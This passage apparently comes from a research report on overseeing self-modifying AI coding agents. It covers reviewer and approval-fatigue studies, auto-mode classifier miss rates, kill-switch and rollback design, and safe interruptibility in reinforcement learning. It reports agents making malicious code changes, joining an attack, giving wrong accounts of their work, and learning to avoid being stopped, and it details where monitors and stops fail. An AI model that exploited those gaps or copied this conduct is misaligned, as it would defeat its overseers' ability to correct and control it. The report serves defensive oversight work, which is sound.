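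Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much reviewers benefit from better information. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer can spot the violation only by knowing where the file's contents came from. Eighty volunteers each used one of four kinds of prompt to judge 12 proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions.

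| What the reviewer saw | Bad actions approved | Good actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

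Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising the facts around the combined effect may also have helped, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit. In the previous section's worked example, asking reviewers like these would be worth about 1.1 with the short description and 3.2 with the linked evidence, compared with 6 for a perfect reviewer.

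When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 bad actions, whether they saw the log or the linked evidence. The coding agent's fine-tuning proposal has a similar structure, because it may carry over the effects of the note about payments tests. A reviewer would need to see the agent's earlier self-modifications as well as the new one.

The agent's explanation for a change can mislead the reviewer as well as inform them. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) describe "rationale-anchored review", in which a reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code, then checks that the two match instead of judging the code independently. They inferred this problem from how companies arrange code review and did not observe it. Still, showing the reviewer the code changes and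 test results first takes little effort and guards against it.

Engineers say they are careful with code written by AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they wanted more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change and 19.4% would block a human-written one. Studies of what reviewers actually do are less reassuring.

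### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of either problem, since most prompts are probably for harmless commands.

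Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue seems to contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. They also had less reason to be careful, because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support making its automated alternative the default, and it would be good for another group to repeat the study.

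*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 real reviews of agent-written pull requests (proposed code changes). As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The typical size of the changes stayed the same, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period. Some of the increase in approval could be justified trust, but the fall in comments suggests less scrutiny.

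Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found an apparently opposite trend. The share of merged agent-written changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written changes, about 14%, by early 2026. The two findings are compatible, because reviews could be becoming more common but less thorough. The share of changes reviewed also depends heavily on the sample. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, although maintainers may have looked at some without commenting.

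### Approving, interrupting and asking

Some experienced users stop approving individual actions and watch for problems instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Interruptions also increase with experience, from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. Users most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%).

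Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it does so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. But only 11% of its stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting, while 35% are to offer a choice between approaches. These percentages are approximate because Claude classified the stops. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

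Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. This is reasonable for ordinary coding, where a user can see a mistake and redirect the agent. Intervention is a weaker safeguard when an agent changes its own components, because those changes may spread to other sessions before they cause visible problems.

### Letting a model answer the prompts

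Auto mode, Anthropic's alternative to manual approval, uses a model to decide most permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. The harness first allows ordinary edits inside the project folder and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading files. Other actions go to a fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to block uncertain cases. If the filter blocks an action, the model reconsiders it with step-by-step reasoning. If the model still refuses, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness refers the matter to the user.

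The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic found that including them made the model worse at catching actions that went too far. This gives some support to the worry that explanations anchor human reviewers, although people and models may differ.

The fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the two stages together also missed more of the real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. They missed nine of 52 (17%), while the fast filter alone missed 6.6%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be well above or below 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example,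 a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, a later version of auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of the commands it would have allowed, so adding their approval to the automated check would have helped little. Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that the automated check is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% still gets through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

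In this design, edits inside the project folder skip the check. A company that used the design for self-modifications would have to close this gap, because the folder may contain the tests used to evaluate the agent's work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### A day's proposals

Suppose the company runs many copies of its coding agent, and together they make 1,000 proposals a day. Of these, 2% are out of bounds. A filter catches 95% of the out-of-bounds proposals and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

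0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 19 + 49 = 68

Reviewers therefore get 68 cases a day, of which 19 are bad proposals. At ten minutes per case, reviewing them takes 11 hours and 20 minutes. The filter also misses one bad proposal, which no one reviews. Because 72% of the cases are false alarms, reviewers will also get used to approving.

The engineers could go faster. At the 33-second median that Hossain and colleagues recorded for linked evidence, they would review 68 cases in less than 40 minutes. But if they made mistakes at the same rate as those volunteers, they would approve four or five of the 19 bad changes. If they did only as well as Anthropic's testers, they would approve 16 or 17.

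The workload depends mostly on false alarms, since nearly all the proposals are acceptable. Each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate adds almost ten cases, or more than an hour and a half of work. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) measured how well various models enforce written policies. One of the best, Perplexity's Decider v1.2, caught 86.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 1.12% of acceptable actions when it worked from definitions of the rules. With examples, it caught 98.7% and wrongly flagged 0.64%. The table applies some of these rates to the same 1,000 proposals.

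| Filter | Cases for review | Real cases among them | Review time | Bad proposals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed rates | 68 | 19 | 11 h 20 min | 1 |
| Auto mode, fast filter only | 102 | 18.7 | 17 h | 1.3 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 20.5 | 16.6 | 3 h 25 min | 3.4 |
| Decider v1.2 with examples | 26 | 19.7 | 4 h 20 min | 0.3 |

These rates were measured on ordinary coding actions and written policies. A filter would probably do worse on self-modifications such as the harmless-looking note about payments tests. Still, the comparison suggests that improving the filter would save more time than asking reviewers to hurry.

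### Four ways to reduce the burden

The company could have engineers review related proposals together, which makes combined effects easier to see. People may also take a larger decision more seriously. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of single permission requests, although they may just have more opinions about plans. However, engineers can miss one bad change among thirty good ones. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that each later change fits it, so the gate would still have to check the exact changes.

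Another option is earned autonomy, in which an agent with a good record gets wider approved bounds, as on the ARYA platform. In practice, people often grant autonomy too broadly. Anthropic reports that about half of active command-line users of Claude Code have written rules that automatically approve some shell commands, and that many of those rules cover every command that runs Python, which allows almost anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) objects more generally that "always allow" rules reduce fatigue by silently expanding what the agent can do unsupervised.

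Writing the rules in advance doesn't necessarily solve this. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task. Participants who judged every action approved 40% of these excessive ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and approved 67% of the excessive actions they were shown. Overall, the rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than case-by-case approval did. The "never" rules always worked, but participants seldom chose them. An operator should therefore set firm refusals for changes to the protected core in advance rather than rely on later prompts.

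AI-assisted review uses a second model to find problems and rank cases for a person. The results for auto mode strongly support it. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) reports less favourable results from a study of 3,109 pull requests. Projects merged 45.2% of those reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans. Of 98 rejected changes with AI-only review, most received largely unhelpful comments. However, merge rates are a poor measure of review quality because projects may leave their least promising changes to the AI tools. A better objection is that the agent proposing a change and the AI reviewing it may share blind spots, especially if they run on the same model.

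Finally, the company could require someone other than the person who set the agent's task to approve the change. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written pull requests had been examined only by the developer who invoked the agent, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Separating the roles takes more work, because an outsider has to learn the context, and a small team may have nobody suitable. It can also make it less clear who is responsible for the change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause review of an AI-written change, about twice the share for human-written changes. So the company should also name an engineer to be responsible for the change after approval.

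None of these remedies suits every proposal. Batch review and a good filter would probably be enough for memory notes, while a new tool or a fine-tuning run is worth an independent engineer's time.

### How review weakens over time

A review process can also get worse without any single part failing. Carlucci and colleagues studied this risk in AI companies that use coding agents on their own software. They constructed a generic company from public documents and applied three methods from systems safety, a field that analyses how accidents arise from interactions between people and machines:

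- STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) looks for missing responsibilities in a plan.
- STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) looks for ways a control could be absent, mistaken or late.
- FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) looks for ways that normal variation in several activities could combine to cause harm.

The STECA analysis found a named role with authority to expand an AI system's deployment but none with authority to reduce it, though such a role may exist without appearing in public documents. The STPA analysis found recurring delays. Monitoring often happens after a session ends, so a warning may reach the reviewer after the code has been added, and an order to stop the agent may come too late.

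The findings most relevant to self-modification came from FRAM. Over several months, a company might grant more exceptions to its permission rules, remove alerts that rarely find anything, and send more changes to the same number of reviewers. Each decision could be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster, so the safeguards weaken together. People also gradually come to judge new agent-written code against earlier agent-written code and tests. When the company installs a new model, the company's monitors may still be calibrated to the old one.

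The public documents also show how little human attention is available. Carlucci and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which people reviewed roughly 30 summaries of flagged activity a week. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderately severe cases in five months, which is six or seven a day, while the company in the example would have 68 a day.

The analysis identifies possible failures but doesn't measure how common they are. It relies on documents about how work is supposed to happen, and language models suggested some of the scenarios. But *Habituation at the Gate* provides some evidence that reviewers drift. Carlucci and colleagues recommend tracking the number and age of permission exceptions, the volume of changes per reviewer, and the quality of a sample of reviews. The company could also test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a fake proposal that they should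 refuse.

### Whether people can keep up

Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that the methods companies use to supervise employees should work for agents too. The argument doesn't depend on a human approving each step, since its author found Claude Code's permission prompts hard to understand and soon gave it blanket permission for many commands. Companies can instead limit each agent's access to what its task requires, track every change, run tests, have an experienced developer review the result, and release it gradually. Some of this is easier with agents than with people, because a company can run a separate copy for each task and delete it if the work is bad. Programmers who spend less time on routine coding will also have more time for review.

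This is persuasive for agents that start each task afresh, but less so for agents that modify themselves, because deleting one copy doesn't undo changes to memory or weights that other copies share. The company would have to supervise the agent's memory, harness and weights the same way it supervises its products.

The opposing view is that self-improving systems will change too quickly for humans to review. Zhang and colleagues, who built the hyperagents, write that such systems could "evolve far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". They logged every prompt, code change and test result in their experiments, but logs only help if someone has time to read them. If the company's agents made 10,000 proposals a day, the assumed filter would produce 680 cases and 113 hours of review, which would occupy 14 engineers full time.

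An operator can avoid that by limiting the number of proposals. If every change waits for approval, the agent cannot change faster than people approve. It is less clear whether operators will keep waiting when approval slows them down. An article in Understanding AI quotes a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, which warns that organisations may have to cut back on human verification or lose to competitors that do. The article replies that good supervision lets organisations keep most of the benefits of AI without giving up control. That seems right for a company maintaining billing software, but less certain for AI developers racing to improve their models.

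Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, address those developers directly. Their proposal came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants. It builds on an earlier call by scientists that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and notes that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. It recommends that developers:

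1. understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even when agents do the work
2. be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs
3. quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research
4. secure their most important software against theft by people or by AI systems

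The first two should be in place before agents automate most of a developer's research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define this as the point where losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the researchers and software engineers. The other two should be in place before agents can rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with little computing power or human help. The thresholds are not binding, but most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so waiting until a threshold arrives would be too late. Safety measures could then fall behind the systems they are meant to control, which Clymer and colleagues call adaptation lag.

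The recommendation about understanding sets a higher standard than explicit approval. Clymer and colleagues say developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. An engineer who approved the coding agent's fine-tuning after reading only the agent's summary of the tests would have given explicit approval without meeting this standard.

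## What must the machinery provide for a stop to work?

An engineer who decides to stop the coding agent depends on software to carry out the decision. In the simplest case, the engineer types "stop" into the agent's session and the agent obeys. This can fail in several ways, and each shows something a better stop needs.

### Five conditions

The agent sees a message only when its harness passes it on. If the harness is waiting for a four-hour training run, or if the agent has introduced a bug into the code that delivers messages, a stop message may go unread. The stop mechanism therefore has to run outside the agent's process (the running program) so that it works even when the harness doesn't. In the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the Singapore AI Safety Institute asks developers to make shutdown a privilege of the surrounding system, outside the agent's reasoning loop. It also cites IMDA's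 case study of OpenClaw, the harness that Ash ran on. IMDA recommends putting kill switches and other critical safeguards on a separate control plane, the part of a computer system that decides what may run and with what access.

An outside stop still fails if the agent can act by a route the stop doesn't control. If the stop blocks only the agent's tool calls, a script the agent has written can keep logging in to the customer database with a saved password. Every consequential action therefore has to pass through a checkpoint that the stop controls, and the surest way to arrange this is to keep passwords away from the agent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on autonomous agents in August 2026. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, it suggests that a proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests, could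 add the credentials without revealing them, and it recommends denying network access by default. Closing the proxy would then stop the script too. For a self-modifying agent, consequential actions include writes to its own memory, harness and weights. Irregular's kelp agent replaced a model while working entirely on the organisation's own machines, so a checkpoint only on outside traffic might not have detected this.

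The proxy also needs to know whether a stop is in force, and a network fault may cut it off from the control plane. If it kept relaying requests in the meantime, a loose cable would disable the stop. A lost connection should therefore mean refusal, which is the fail-closed rule again. One way to build this is to give the agent permission that expires after L seconds and renew it only while the control plane responds. If the longest single action takes d seconds, the agent's last action ends no later than

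L + d

seconds after the stop, even if the connection fails at the worst moment. With a 60-second permission and actions of up to 20 seconds, that is 80 seconds. With a password that stays valid for 12 hours, it could be more than 12 hours, which is a good reason to follow the NCSC's advice to keep credentials short-lived. The price is some lost work. A control plane that is down 0.1% of the time would halt the agent for nearly nine hours a year, sometimes in the middle of a task.

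People can also fail to respond. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is that the company should pause the activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Pausing when nobody responds is sensible, but 30 minutes is a long time for agents that change themselves. At 1,000 proposals a day, the company's agents would produce about 20 more in that time. The company could hold all self-modifications from the moment of the alert with very little disruption.

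The agent must also be unable to edit the stop program or anything it depends on, including the address where the proxy finds the control plane, the firewall rules, and the accounts that can restart a service. If the agent can write to any of these, it can disable the stop, perhaps by accident while tidying up a configuration file. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that Huawei's policy for its HarmonyOS system forbids agents from disabling functions that end a process. This prohibition is useful, but it is safer never to give the agent that power. Luo and colleagues propose that an independently controlled service should hold a robot's emergency stops and the authority to deploy new versions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC similarly advises separating the machines that run the agent from those that run the model,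 and warns that agents may find weaknesses in how people have configured the controls.

Finally, something other than the agent has to record what happened. After a stop, the company needs to know which changes were under way and which version it last approved, and the agent's own account may be as wrong as Ash's was. In Ganesan's Infinity Machine, the kernel records every tool call itself and never relies on an agent's report of what it ran. Luo and colleagues want the record of each change to include the prompt or memory behind it, the versions of the data and evaluator, and the test results, as well as details like those Gertler and colleagues list. The NCSC adds that, where possible, nobody should be able to alter the logs afterwards.

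There is broad agreement on most of these conditions, but the Singapore Consensus draws on published policies and designs and doesn't report tests of how often real stops succeed.

### When a stop arrives halfway through a change

Stopping a self-modification can leave the agent half-changed, just as stopping an ordinary action can leave the outside world half-changed, and the company may have been counting on that agent to clean up.

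Suppose the company has approved the fine-tuned model and is deploying it to four servers. If the model has 27 billion weights, like the largest one that Fan and colleagues tested, it takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Copying it to one server takes about seven minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second link. The company copies the new weights over the old ones, one server at a time, and someone presses stop after ten minutes. One server now has the new model, the second has a file that is part new and part old, and the other two still have the old model. The agent's prompt, which the company rewrote to suit the new model, may already be in use on all four servers, and nobody has tested this combination.

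Software engineers have long dealt with similar problems in databases and releases, and their methods work here too. The first is staging, in which the company copies the new weights into a separate folder that no running service reads. If a stop interrupts the copying, it leaves a useless file that someone can delete.

The company also needs to give each complete configuration, including the weights, prompts, tools, harness code and memory format, its own version label and never overwrite it. Luo and colleagues point out that an old component may not work with newer versions of the others, so a rollback should restore a compatible set. A checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, lets each server confirm that its copy is complete.

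Activation should then be all or nothing. Each server loads the new version in the background and reports that it is ready. The control plane waits for every report before it changes the single entry that names the current version. That entry holds either the old label or the new one, so a stop can't leave it half changed. Because four servers can't all switch at the same instant, and a canary deployment deliberately runs two versions side by side, each session should use one complete version from start to finish, and a server that can't confirm its version should get no work.

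| When the stop arrives | What is on the servers | What should run next |
|---|---|---|
| During copying | The old version and an incomplete new one | The old version |
| After copying, before the switch | Two complete versions, with the old one current | The old version, with the pending switch cancelled |
| After the switch | Two complete versions, with the new one current | The old version if the new one is under suspicion, otherwise the new one |

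The cancellation in the second row is easy to forget. If the switch is waiting in a queue, restarting the servers could complete the change the engineer meant to stop. The agent should therefore restart on the last approved version, and the company should require a new approval before anyone tries the change again.

Agents can also make themselves easier to interrupt by saving their work in a usable form as they go. The Infinity Machine checks a spending cap before every model call, so a run can end at any turn. Its agents have to keep their solution folder up to date throughout, because the system scores whatever is there when the run ends.

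### What one stop leaves running

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". The much smaller coding agent has no single plug either, so even a well-built stop may end only the process the engineer was watching.

| What may continue | Why | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
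| Sub-agents, which the agent started to do part of its work | They are separate processes | Withdraw access from the whole group |
| A training run on another machine | That machine's scheduler controls it | Cancel it in the scheduler |
| Fixes waiting for automatic release | The release system already has them | Freeze the queue |
| A task set for tonight | It will start a fresh copy of the agent | Disable the schedule |
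| A customer application on the same weights | It is a different service | Load the old weights or take the application offline |

The Infinity Machine deliberately hands long jobs to a background program so that they keep running when the operator closes the terminal window. This is convenient for research, but closing the window doesn't stop them. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so someone has to find out whether it is pending or complete.

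The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous activity immediately. Turner reports that, besides ending the agent's process, the organisation may have to restrict network access and cut the link between the agents and the infrastructure that runs their model. Without that link, sub-agents and scheduled copies can't decide anything. But a script that the agent has already started doesn't need the model, so the organisation has to cut network access as well. It makes sense to withdraw access before ending the processes, since many systems automatically restart a process that ends unexpectedly.

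If the coding agent and a customer application reach the same model through the same account, the company can't cut off the agent without cutting off its customers, so people may hesitate to stop it. Separate accounts would solve that problem, but they wouldn't help if the weights themselves were bad, because the application would then need the old weights too.

A stop may have to reach beyond the run where a problem was found. On 28 July, monitoring at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, flagged data leaving a testing system, and staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project during one run. AISI stopped that run and all related evaluations. This was disruptive but reasonable, because staff couldn't yet know whether the other runs had the same problem.

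Little published guidance covers this kind of cleanup. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says its consensus doesn't cover how to retire an agent safely, which includes revoking its credentials and ending its sub-agents and background tasks.

### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill. The organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer access any systems and are no longer doing anything. Checking access matters because an agent can acknowledge an order while its tools keep working. The article recommends drilling agents as a team, citing a July 2026 incident in which about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately took part in an attack on another company's systems.

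For the coding agent, the most informative drill would interrupt a self-modification. The company could start installing a harmless test version, press stop at a random moment, and check each row of the table above by trying the agent's credentials, looking for new network traffic and database writes, and confirming which version runs after a restart. In some drills it should also disconnect the control plane to test whether the proxy refuses. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, but the company should also hold drills at night if the agent works then.

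According to the article, organisations should give agents no access until they are sure the agents will stop. No number of drills can provide that certainty. If a stop fails one time in ten, the company has a 35% chance of completing ten drills without seeing a failure. The company would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident of the 99.9% reliability in Khan and colleagues' hospital example. These figures assume that the drills resemble real emergencies. Drills are therefore better at finding broken stops than at proving that a stop is reliable, and the company still needs to limit what the agent can do before anyone stops it.

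Drills for stopping an agent should also cover restarting it. Gulf News recommends agreeing in advance who may stop an agent and who may approve its restart, because the original problem could continue if the agent restarts before staff have checked unfinished transactions.

### What a rollback can't restore

Once the agent has stopped, the company can load an earlier version, but that doesn't correct any customer records the agent garbled or recall any data it leaked. The Singapore AI Safety Institute therefore makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and reversing its effects. It cites a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions so that people can undo them together. That could work well for code changes and database edits, but for emails and payments, the company can usually only send a correction or ask for a refund.

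The earlier version may also have become unsafe. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly optimise small programs that were supposed to act only with permission. One optimised program saved time by rechecking its permission only when a version number changed, and it passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, which someone else could withdraw without changing that number, and the program kept acting after losing permission. In 22 of 48 experimental histories, a system that chose programs by their old scores kept an unsafe one, although the archive always contained a correct alternative. When the system rescored the programs with current tests, its choices were correct on the main test suite in all 48 histories, but three of the chosen programs still acted without permission in a separate set of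 tests.

Rejecting bad changes doesn't fix this either, because most gates keep the current version when no proposal passes, even if that version has started to fail. Zhang and colleagues gave two editing models 42 failed programs each and compared this rule with one that fell back to the original, correct program. In all 14 cases where every proposed repair also failed, the usual rule left the unsafe program running, while the fallback restored safety.

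The researchers recommend restoring an earlier version only if it passes the current tests, and pausing if none does. In their main study, this approach ended with fully correct programs and cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests. The programs were small, and the researchers had a correct original to return to. The company has no version of its coding agent that it knows to be correct, so it would depend more heavily on its tests and might have to pause more often. But the study's main lesson, that the last approved version needs a fresh check before it goes back into service, should still apply.

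### Faults that later versions inherit

A rollback also doesn't undo what the faulty version has already passed on. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated robot that saved a faulty program for judging whether its attempts succeeded. Of the 699 later attempts that the program marked as successful, 91% were failures. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%. Three runs are too few to show how large the effect usually is, but they illustrate how one saved mistake can distort what the robot learns afterwards.

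Better gates reduce such mistakes but don't eliminate them. In the *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) experiments, safeguards cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The retention failures were concentrated in a few lines of development, so average performance could improve while some agents got much worse, and an operator who watched only the average could miss the agents that needed repair.

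There is little research on how to make that repair. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, reviewed 683 papers and found that most of the work concerns which updates to admit, when stored information becomes active, and how to contain a failure where it appears. They found little evidence on repairing what later versions inherit, or on whether the fault returns once the agent starts changing itself again. Chen and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that a repair worked means checking every later place where the fault could reappear. Given how little evidence there is, operators should have more confidence in their ability to block a bad change than in their ability to remove one, though repair may still be possible.

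They also warn that blocking an event doesn't fix its cause. Suppose the coding agent reruns a failed payments test until it passes, then tries to release the fix, and the gate blocks the release. The note with the instruction to rerun the tests is still in the agent's memory. Deleting it wouldn't undo any effect it had already had on later notes or the fine-tuned model.

To repair this properly, the company would have to find every session that loaded the note, recheck the fixes that engineers merged from those sessions, and remove any later notes that depend on it. It would then retrain the model from the old weights without the affected examples. Zhang and colleagues' results support going back to the old weights, because repairs that began from the original program succeeded more often than repairs to the failed one, although the advantage varied between editing models. Finally, the company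 would plant a payments bug that appears only occasionally to see whether the agent reports it, then repeat the test after the agent has made more changes to itself. All of this requires a record of which sessions used which version. Without one, the company's safest option is to go back to a version from before the note, if that version passes today's tests, and lose every good change since.

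## How can a learning agent be interrupted without learning to avoid it?

An agent can learn to avoid being stopped even if every stop works. In the earlier example, engineers often stop the coding agent's daytime releases, and training on that record pushes the agent towards releasing at night. Whether the company can prevent this depends on how the agent learns.

### How interruptions bias learning

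In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would still prefer it to fetch boxes. The robot has learned from the person's interventions as if they were part of the task. Staying indoors is fairly harmless, but if the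 robot could disable its off switch, it might learn to do that for the same reason.

### Overriding the agent's choice

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to make the interruption override the agent's choice of action, instead of changing the world around it. Their scheme has three parts:

- The interruption signal, I, depends on everything that has happened so far. It is 1 if, for example, the operator has pressed the button, and 0 if nothing calls for a stop.
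- The interruption policy, π_INT, is what the agent does when interrupted, such as standing still.
- The probability θₜ is how likely the agent is to obey a signal at step t.

An operator called INT (here a mathematical operation, not a person) combines these with the agent's ordinary policy, π:

INT(π) = θₜ I × π_INT + (1 − θₜ I) × π

The agent follows the interruption policy with probability θₜ I and its own policy otherwise. If someone has pressed the button (I = 1) and θₜ is 0.9, the agent stops nine times out of ten. θₜ is a setting in the agent's software and does not depend on how often people press the button.

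A policy π is safely interruptible if, for any signal and any interruption policy, some sequence of θₜ rising towards 1 still lets the agent learn to act optimally for the uninterrupted task. To check this, take the history h that the interrupted agent has actually produced, and suppose that interruptions end there. Let V*(h) be the reward the best possible policy would then expect, and V(h) the reward π would expect. The strong version of the definition requires

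V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as the agent gains experience. The weak version requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero.

An agent that meets this definition learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, but it has no reason to keep the stop switch working. If the switch blocked the shortest route to the boxes, the robot might remove it to clear the way. The robot also wouldn't prepare for a stop it knew was coming. Orseau and Armstrong say that a scheduled interruption, such as an hour of maintenance at 2 a.m., may need a completely different solution, because the agent should wind up its work beforehand.

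The definition also assumes that the reward is already correct, so the agent has nothing to learn from being stopped. This assumption is often false for a coding agent. If engineers stop a release because it would break customers' accounts, the company wants the agent to learn that the release was bad, but not that releases go better when nobody is watching.

### Why the stop may have to fail sometimes

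If a stop ended every trip in the rain, the robot would never learn what fetching boxes in the rain is worth. The proofs that an agent finds the best policy require it to keep trying every action in every situation, however long it runs. This requirement limits how quickly θₜ can approach 1.

Suppose the agent has been in a situation n times. It picks a random action with probability c/√n and obeys the stop with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants no greater than 1. Even if someone always presses the button there, the chance that the agent makes a free random choice is

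(c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′/n

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, which is enough to keep the agent exploring. If it obeyed with probability 1 − c′/n instead, the chance would be cc′/n^1.5. Those chances have a finite sum, so the agent might try an action a few times and never again.

This is a problem for an emergency stop, because with c′ = 1, an agent that has been in a situation 10,000 times still ignores one press in 100. Orseau and Armstrong also allow a schedule based on the total number of steps, 1 − c′/log t, under which the agent would ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps.

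No operator should accept that from a real stop, but the proofs cover the worst case, in which someone might press the button at every opportunity. If engineers stop only some of the coding agent's daytime releases, the agent gets the experience it needs from the rest, and the stop can work every time. The difficulty arises only when the agent keeps learning while in use, so an operator can also avoid it by training the agent first and switching off learning before anyone starts interrupting it.

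### Q-learning and Sarsa

Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, respond to interruptions in opposite ways. Each keeps a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After the agent receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′, the algorithm updates Q(s, a). The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

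Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

In Q-learning, "max" picks the best action available in the new situation, even if the agent doesn't take it. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent takes next. Researchers call Sarsa on-policy because it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, and Q-learning off-policy because it can learn about a better one.

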